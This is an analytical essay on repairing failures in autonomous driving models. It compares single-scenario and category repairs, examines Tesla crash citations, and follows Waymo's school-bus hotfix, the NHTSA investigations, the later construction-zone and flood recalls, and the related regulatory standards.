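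In their calculation, one of M scenarios turns up at random in each round, and the developer attempts a repair if the model still fails it. If each repair fixes a single scenario, the expected number of rounds to fix them all is (M / p_R) × H_M. If each repair fixes one of K equal categories of scenarios, the expected number is (K / p_P) × H_K. Here p_R and p_P are the chances that an attempt succeeds in each case, and H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

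With 1,000 scenarios and 100 categories, repairing single scenarios takes about 15,000 rounds if each attempt has a 50% chance of success. Category repairs take about 2,100 rounds if one attempt in four succeeds, as assumed earlier, and about 5,200 (1,000 × 5.19) if only one in ten does.

Category repair needs fewer rounds whenever

p_P / p_R > (K × H_K) / (M × H_M)

In this example the right-hand side is about 0.07, so category repair would come out ahead with any success rate above about 3.5%.

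The number of rounds overstates the work, because the formulas also count rounds in which the developer has already repaired the scenario that turns up and no retraining is needed. Single repairs take M / p_R = 2,000 attempts on average and category repairs take K / p_P = 1,000. So category repair finishes in about a third of the time but saves only half of the retraining attempts. If one attempt at a category takes more than twice as much work as an attempt at a single scenario, which is plausible because it needs more varied data and tests, category repair is more work in total.

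By the paper's formulas, the backlog of failures that the developer has seen but not yet repaired peaks at about 250 scenarios with single repairs and 230 with category repairs. The gap widens by 5,000 rounds, when about 75 scenarios remain with single repairs and 7 with category repairs.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation treats every scenario as equally likely, but on real roads some are far more common than others. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 scenarios account for 90% of encounters. After 1,000 rounds of single repairs, the car fails about 90% less often than at the start, because the developer has repaired nearly all the common failures. With equal exposure, the reduction would be only 39%. With unequal exposure, however, repairing all 1,000 scenarios would take about 133,000 rounds.

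Categories would help most if each contained one common scenario and nine rare ones. Finding the common failure would then lead the developer to the rare ones, and category repair would still take about 5,200 rounds. If the common scenarios were in separate categories, category repair would take about 46,000 rounds. The argument for category repair is therefore strongest when a frequent, minor failure has the same cause as a rare, dangerous one.

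Assuming no forgetting may not favour both strategies equally, although Chang and colleagues say it does. A single repair with a 50% chance of success fixes half a scenario on average. If each retraining also breaks half a scenario elsewhere, the number of failures doesn't fall on average. An attempt at a category of ten with a 10% chance of success fixes one scenario on average, so it could break twice as many before the gain was cancelled. But retraining for a whole category may change the weights more and so break more scenarios.

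The calculation assigns each scenario to exactly one category, but the paper's own example, a failure to stop for a fire truck at night, involves three. These are yielding to public service vehicles, taking care around flashing lights and driving in low visibility. The failure might come from any of these or from their combination, and the developer has to find out which before choosing a category to repair. Having more than one plausible category lowers the chance of success, and nobody has measured that chance for real driving models.

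The most important assumption may be that a successful attempt repairs the whole category. In Luo and colleagues' pedestrian test, 23.5% of ReCogDrive's plans still led to a collision after five rounds of retraining on that category. Suppose each category repair fixes nine scenarios out of ten. The developer would notice each of the remaining 100 only after it occurred on the road, and repairing them one at a time would take about 10,400 rounds, twice as long as the category repairs were supposed to take in total. Testing held-out members of the category in simulation can avoid much of this wait, so category repair depends heavily on the quality of those tests.

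### The fire truck and the school bus

Chang and colleagues use the fire truck crash of 2023 and the supposed school-bus crash of 2025 to illustrate the danger of single repairs, but the sources they cite don't support their account. They infer from the lack of reported fire truck crashes since 2023 that the developer patched that scenario. They attribute the school-bus crash to the same driving system and take it as evidence that the root cause remained.

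ABC7 Bay Area's *Tesla that hit fire truck in deadly I-680 crash in Walnut Creek* (2023) reports that Tesla's driver-assistance system was in use and that the crash killed the driver and injured four firefighters. The article does not mention a patch. For the school bus, the paper cites Dnistran's *Tesla Model Y Driving On FSD Knocks Down Kid-Sized Dummies* (2025), which describes a test staged by the Dawn Project, a group that campaigns against Tesla's software. The group drove a new Model Y past a stopped school bus eight times, and the car hit a child-sized dummy each time.

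The two cars also probably had different systems. According to Fox 5 DC's *Feds suspect Tesla that hit fire truck in deadly I-680 crash*, the car in the 2023 crash was a 2014 Model S, and authorities suspected it was using Autopilot. The 2025 car, a Model Y, was running Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a different Tesla product. The failures differ as well. The Model S drove into a fire truck, while the Model Y passed a school bus's stop sign and hit a dummy crossing the road. Although both failures involve a public service vehicle, a car could learn to avoid stationary trucks without learning to obey a school bus's stop sign.

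The order of events is also wrong. Jalopnik's *Tesla Running So-Called 'Full Self-Driving' Software Splatters 'Child' In School Bus Test* reports that the Dawn Project had warned Tesla about school buses two and a half years earlier, which would be around the end of 2022, before the fire truck crash.

A lack of reported crashes is weak evidence that a failure has been patched, because cars rarely meet a fire truck parked across a freeway and not every crash makes the news. Reports of similar crashes also continued. In June 2024 a Tesla hit a parked police car whose officers were attending another accident, and the driver said he had been using "self-drive", according to ABC News' *Tesla driver tells police he was using 'self-drive' system*.

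Tesla's record is a better argument against trusting an announced fix. In January 2018, a Model S using automated controls hit a parked fire truck, according to *Car with automated vehicle controls crashes into fire truck* from the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US. In autumn 2021, Tesla updated Autopilot to detect emergency lights better in poor light, according to Fortune (2022). The 2023 crash happened at about four in the morning, and the truck had its lights on. It isn't clear whether that car had received the update, but the crash fell within the broad category of conditions the update was meant to address.

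Tesla later recalled Autopilot to improve its warnings to inattentive drivers. Fortune (2024) reports that NHTSA's investigators could not find a difference between the warnings before and after the recall, and asked Tesla how it had developed and tested the remedy. The remedy was aimed at the warnings, with no sign of retraining, but an absence of crash reports can't replace this kind of comparison between old and new versions.

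### When a single repair makes sense

Chang and colleagues accept that reacting to single failures is sometimes right. A targeted fix is fast, costs little and fits the way companies already respond to incidents, which matters when a failure is urgent. Such fixes may also be enough in the long run if the possible failures are few and easy to list, if they share no causes, or if repairing a whole category of failures is far harder than repairing one scenario. They add that good datasets may already be enough for narrow tasks, such as detecting a fixed set of object types.

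The paper's calculation shows how much a poor choice of categories can add to the developer's work. If every scenario has its own cause, then K = M, and with p_P still at 10% the developer needs about 75,000 rounds instead of 15,000. The paper says that even in this case the backlog would be no worse than with single repairs. That is true only if both kinds of repair are equally likely to succeed, but the paper assumes that category repairs succeed less often. With the numbers above, the backlog would peak at about 700 scenarios instead of 250.

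The proposed method is also far from finished. The paper lists six open problems, including how to find all the relevant conditions in written requirements, how to identify which ones a given failure involves, and how to choose between new data and a new training method. Until someone solves these problems, engineers will have to do most of the work of choosing categories, even though this step was meant to reduce the need for people.

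Repairing a single failure is easier to specify and test than repairing a category of failures. The developer knows that the failure is real, has a recording of it and can rerun the old model. A category is a hypothesis about what the failures have in common, and it may be wrong. After the van incident, the team could reasonably restrict the cars at once, repair the recorded case, and meanwhile test whether the old model also fails when hedges or parked buses block its view. If it does, the team has evidence for a category and can retrain on all these cases together.

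The same team could also measure the quantities it would otherwise have to assume in the calculation. It could retrain one copy of the old model on van scenes alone and another on vans, hedges and buses, with the same amount of training. It could then test both on held-out obstacles of other kinds and on the rest of the operational design domain. Repeating this for several failures would show how often each kind of repair succeeds and how much other behavior it breaks.

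## What happened on the road after a fix was declared

On 17 November 2025, Waymo finished installing a software fix for cars that drove past stopped school buses. Every US state requires drivers to stop when a school bus extends the hinged stop sign on its side, because children may be about to cross. Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, kept recording violations after the fix, and two federal agencies investigated, so the public knows more about what followed this update than most other driving-software updates.

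### The update that caused the failure

A software update caused the failure, according to the recall report that Waymo filed with NHTSA on 10 December 2025. Waymo's cars already had features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, and these had not caused this behaviour before. The update, dated 20 August 2025, reached the fleet broadly in mid-September and changed how the driving system predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, when a car was yielding to a school bus, its software sometimes classified it as being in the way, and the car drove on while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

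Running the old and new releases through the same school-bus scenarios might have revealed this regression, but only if each run lasted long enough. A test that ended as soon as the car stopped would have recorded a pass.

On 22 September, Waymo's field monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove past it. The company later identified this as the first known case. The same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a bus while students were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the car came from a side street, stopped, and then passed in front of the bus and down its other side. The two descriptions may refer to the same event, although the car slows in one and stops in the other. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta case from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million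 miles a week, and the agency thought similar earlier incidents were very likely.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to release the correction as a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, "following successful validation". The recall report does not include the number of tests, the pass criterion or the failure rate for either version.

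The report also doesn't say that Waymo retrained anything. It attributes the failure to the new predictions, but describes the fix as a change in priorities, so that the driving system no longer ranks getting out of the way above staying stopped for a school bus. It doesn't say whether Waymo also corrected the predictions. If Waymo didn't, the system might still wrongly determine that a car is blocking other priority vehicles.

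On 24 November, Topka (2025), writing for NHTSA's defects office in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo whether it had developed a fix and planned to file a recall for it. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Every affected car already had the hotfix by then, so the recall changed nothing on the road.

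### What the cameras in Austin recorded

The Austin Independent School District has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* describes how software flags possible violations, staff at the camera company filter the videos, and the district's police decide whether to cite the vehicle's owner. The resulting count doesn't depend on Waymo's monitoring, but it leaves out any violation that the software or the reviewers miss.

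By 20 November the count had reached 19 violations since the school year began in August, or about 1.5 a week. In its letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), Austin ISD complained that five of these came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. In one of the five, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

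Those five violations are weak evidence that the hotfix failed, because Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November and some or all of the cars involved may have had the old software. The violations are better evidence that Waymo assured the district too early.

The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo refused and that it had received a 20th citation by 1 December. A pause would have protected the students even if the hotfix had failed, but it would also have prevented most of the encounters that could show whether the hotfix worked.

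In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and spent four hours there. The company told FOX 7 Austin that it was collecting data on light patterns and conditions, which suggests that it also had doubts about how well its cars recognised a bus's signals. The recall report describes a different problem, in which the car had already begun to yield. The hotfix was already on every car, so the data can't have contributed to it, but Waymo may have used the data for a later update.

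FOX 7 Austin lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, which brought the total to 24. (13 December was a Saturday, so that date may be wrong.) Another violation followed on 14 January, and in early March The Texas Tribune reported a total of 25 tickets. Waymo said in January that it had seen "material improvement" since the update.

Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told the Tribune that "the Waymos were not learning". By his figures, about 98% of people cited in the autumn semester did not receive a second citation. The comparison is unfair to Waymo, because a fleet meets far more school buses than one commuter does, but he is right that a ticket doesn't change how the cars drive. Their behaviour changes when Waymo releases new software, and a successful fix should then reach every car at once.

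### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

The violation on 12 January had a different cause from the one in the recall report. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account.

Shortly before eight in the morning, in clear weather, a school bus stopped to pick up students on a street with two lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars drove past the bus. The Waymo car then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who can advise the car from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out.

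After the hotfix, the car seems to have behaved as intended, at least at first. It stopped and stayed where it was until it received a wrong answer. Someone who counts only illegal passes would see this as a failure of the hotfix, while an engineer who asks about the mechanism would probably put it in a separate failure family. Both views are useful, because the hotfix may have removed the mechanism in the recall report, but a student at the kerb faces the same danger whichever mechanism sends the car past the bus.

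The incident also shows that a test can leave out part of the system. If engineers simulate the car with no remote assistant, or with one who always answers correctly, they will not see this failure. A more complete test would include wrong answers from the assistant and check whether the car drives on even when its own cameras show an extended stop arm. Developers could also change the procedure, for example by requiring a second person to confirm that a car may pass a school bus.

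NHTSA had asked about this possibility before it happened. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, defined the system under investigation to include equipment and software outside the car. In it, NHTSA asked Waymo to explain what part remote assistance plays in deciding whether a car may pass a stopped school bus.

### What the public counts can support

The Austin count rose from 19 on 20 November to 24 in mid-January, which is five violations in about eight weeks. How many to expect at the earlier rate of 1.5 a week depends on how long the schools were closed. If the violations occur independently, the chance of seeing five or fewer with no real improvement follows from the Poisson distribution:

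| Weeks without school | Violations expected at the earlier rate | Chance of five or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 2% |
| 2 | 9 | 12% |
| 3 | 7.5 | 24% |

Five violations are consistent with a reduction. But allowing for two weeks of winter holiday and a week off for Thanksgiving, an unchanged fleet would have five or fewer violations about a quarter of the time. The calculation also treats the rate of 1.5 violations a week as exact, although it is an estimate from 19 events, so the evidence for an improvement is a little weaker than the table suggests. The count shows much more clearly that Waymo's cars had not stopped passing school buses illegally.

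It is harder to say how many of these violations the hotfix should have prevented. In its recall report, Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all from 25 September to 14 November. Austin alone had issued 20 by the time Waymo filed, so at least eight were not among the 12. Some of those may fall outside these dates, and others may have had causes the hotfix didn't address.

The violations in Atlanta also seem to have had more than one cause. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases since May 2025, the latest on 11 November. A software release dated 20 August cannot have caused a violation in May, so even a perfect repair of the defect in the recall report might not have prevented every violation.

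The most important missing number is how many stopped school buses the cars met. Five violations would be a bigger improvement than they seem if Waymo doubled its driving in Austin over the winter, but the hotfix might have achieved nothing if Waymo steered its cars away from school routes. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said he believed the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses. His claim can't be checked without the number of encounters, which is needed to turn the district's citation counts (more than 7,000 to all vehicles and 24 to Waymo) into rates.

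In its information request, NHTSA asks for most of what a proper field check would need. This includes the number of times each car had met a stopped school bus and, for every incident, the software version, the cause and the time of any call for remote assistance. NHTSA also asks for every relevant test, with its measures and criteria, which should show what Waymo meant by "successful validation".

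With such records, Waymo could use the rollout as a test. Between 5 and 17 November, some of its cars had the hotfix and others did not, on the same streets and in the same weeks. Comparing illegal passes per encounter in the two groups would rule out differences in season or school calendar, as long as Waymo did not choose which cars to update first based on where they drove. Citations alone would be too few, since Austin's usual rate would produce only two or three in twelve days. Waymo's logs should contain more events, including passes that no bus camera recorded and near misses in which a car started to move and then stopped.

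### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy from an earlier recall was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), but the recall report listed 3,067, and neither source explains the difference. NHTSA says that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo completed the remedy. The agency also wants to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

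A query can lead to a new or wider recall, or NHTSA may conclude that the remedy was adequate and that the later incidents had other causes. Opening a query does not mean the agency has found that the fix failed, and in mid-November 2026 it had only just begun this one.

NHTSA must be counting incidents that the two school districts did not report publicly, because its statement otherwise seems to contradict the public counts. At least 16 of Austin's 25 violations and all six Atlanta cases happened by 17 November 2025, so at least 22 of the 31 came before the remedy was complete.

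The total number of incidents NHTSA counted is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), an unsigned blog post whose author reports having read NHTSA's opening document. The post says the document lists eight citations from Austin but withholds the number of reports from Waymo. Between five and nine of Austin's violations came after the remedy date, so the eight citations could be for those violations, but the post does not explain the figure.

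NHTSA also uses a broader definition of an incident than Waymo's recall report does. The recall covers cars that yielded to a school bus and then moved off too early. NHTSA's information request covers any pass while the stop arm was out, as well as passes while a bus was preparing to load passengers or finishing. A car that never slowed down would count for NHTSA but would not fit the recalled defect. An incident can also count without a citation, and the first case that Waymo linked to the defect had none.

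The period after the remedy is much longer than the period before it, so even a large majority of incidents after the remedy wouldn't show that the cars had got worse. If there were 40 incidents in the ten school weeks before the remedy and 60 in the forty school weeks after it, 60% of all incidents would have come after the remedy, even though the weekly number fell from 4 to 1.5. The fleet may also have met more school buses each week as Waymo expanded. NHTSA's statement does show that a substantial share of the known incidents happened with the hotfix installed.

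Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. The claim is the company's own, but it is specific and, if true, better evidence than the winter count. There are about 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. Austin alone would have issued about 30 citations over those weeks at the original rate, and at least 12 at the lower winter rate. Zero would be very unlikely by chance at either rate, as long as the district kept its cameras running and Waymo kept driving near its buses.

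A clean record since March would not show that the November hotfix worked. Violations continued for weeks after it, and Waymo had time to change much else before the spring, including its software, its instructions to remote assistants and its routes. The record would be evidence about how the cars drove from March onwards, but it would cover only passes that led to citations, and a city without cameras on its buses may issue very few.

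This difference between one update and the current state of the fleet may become a separate dispute. According to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires*, Waymo would welcome further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to driving software that changes over time. The company has a point, since by November 2026 its cars had presumably received many later releases. But if a company could answer every question about a failed fix by pointing to its newest software, nobody would learn why the earlier validation had missed the problem, and the company could repeat the mistake with its next fix.

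### Repeated failures on freeways and in floods

Waymo's construction-zone recall followed a similar course. According to the company's recall report to NHTSA, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times on 11 and 19 April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction by driving between the cones that marked the closure. The system had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

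Waymo's June software update was supposed to make the cars give construction zones more priority and slow down when they might be in one. All of Waymo's driverless cars had the update by 29 June. On 5 November, three of them drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on another freeway.

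California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded on 11 November by banning Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department pointed out that the new incidents came after corrective action for the ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets but continued testing with trained people behind the wheel, Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The company says the encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions.

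The November incidents show that the June software did not end construction-zone incursions. It may still have corrected the causes found in May, since the November incidents may have had different causes. Waymo could test this by running the May and November events with both the pre-June software and the current version. If both versions fail in the November events but only the older one fails in the May events, the June update fixed the recorded cases but not every cause of these incursions.

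All affected cars had the restrictions from the flooding recall by 20 April 2026, but CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The recall concerned standing water on faster roads, so the restrictions may not have applied on those streets.

In its query into Tesla's Autopilot recall, NHTSA compared driver warnings before and after the update. An outsider can't easily make such a comparison for Waymo's school-bus fix, because Waymo owns every affected car and had replaced the old software on all of them by 17 November 2025. Only Waymo can rerun the old version, unless NHTSA obtains the software or requires the test.

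### What regulators and standards require

US law relies mainly on manufacturers to judge their own repairs. NHTSA doesn't approve new driving systems in advance, and companies certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. A company that finds a safety defect must report it and remedy it free of charge. If the repair isn't adequate within a reasonable time, the federal vehicle-safety statute requires the company to replace the vehicle or refund the price. This requirement has little effect on a company that owns all the affected cars. NHTSA can also hold a hearing on whether a remedy is adequate and order further action.

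A company has to describe the remedy in its recall report. When Waymo filed its flooding recall before it had a final remedy, NHTSA told it to supply the description in an amended report. But the rules don't set a test that a software remedy has to pass, or a number of miles it has to drive without repeating the failure. NHTSA gets detailed evidence through information requests, like the one it sent about the school buses. A company that refuses to answer one faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The public may never see the answers, since companies can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential.

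California has put more of the burden of proof on Waymo in the freeway case. The ban stays in place until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, including evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Under the federal procedure, by contrast, Waymo's cars kept driving past school buses while NHTSA asked questions. The department's public statement gives no numerical threshold for "effective", so its engineers will still have to judge how much testing is enough.

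Countries that apply the UN's vehicle regulations, including EU members and Japan, approve vehicle types before sale. UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, requires manufacturers to have a system for managing updates, which the authorities audit. For each update, the manufacturer has to record its purpose, the functions it may affect, and confirmation that it passed verification and validation. If the update affects an approved function, the manufacturer may need a new or extended approval. For a retrained model, an accurate record would often have to list every function as possibly affected.

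UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers and controls its speed within a lane. It requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents after sale, correct the gaps they find and report critical incidents to the authorities. The UN's vehicle forum has also drawn up a broader regulation for automated driving systems, which relies on a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough), audits of how the company manages safety, and reports from the road. Under these rules the manufacturer must look for recurrences itself, rather than rely on a school district to report them. The US is not a party to the agreement behind these regulations, so they don't apply to Waymo's cars there.

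ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a voluntary specification unless a law or contract makes it binding. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the AI system, manage the data used for training and testing, and support their claims with an assurance argument. After release, they monitor the system in the field and review the argument when the system changes. For the school-bus hotfix, they would explain why the evidence covers the updated system and revise that explanation after the next illegal pass. The specification leaves the developer to choose and justify the acceptable failure rate.
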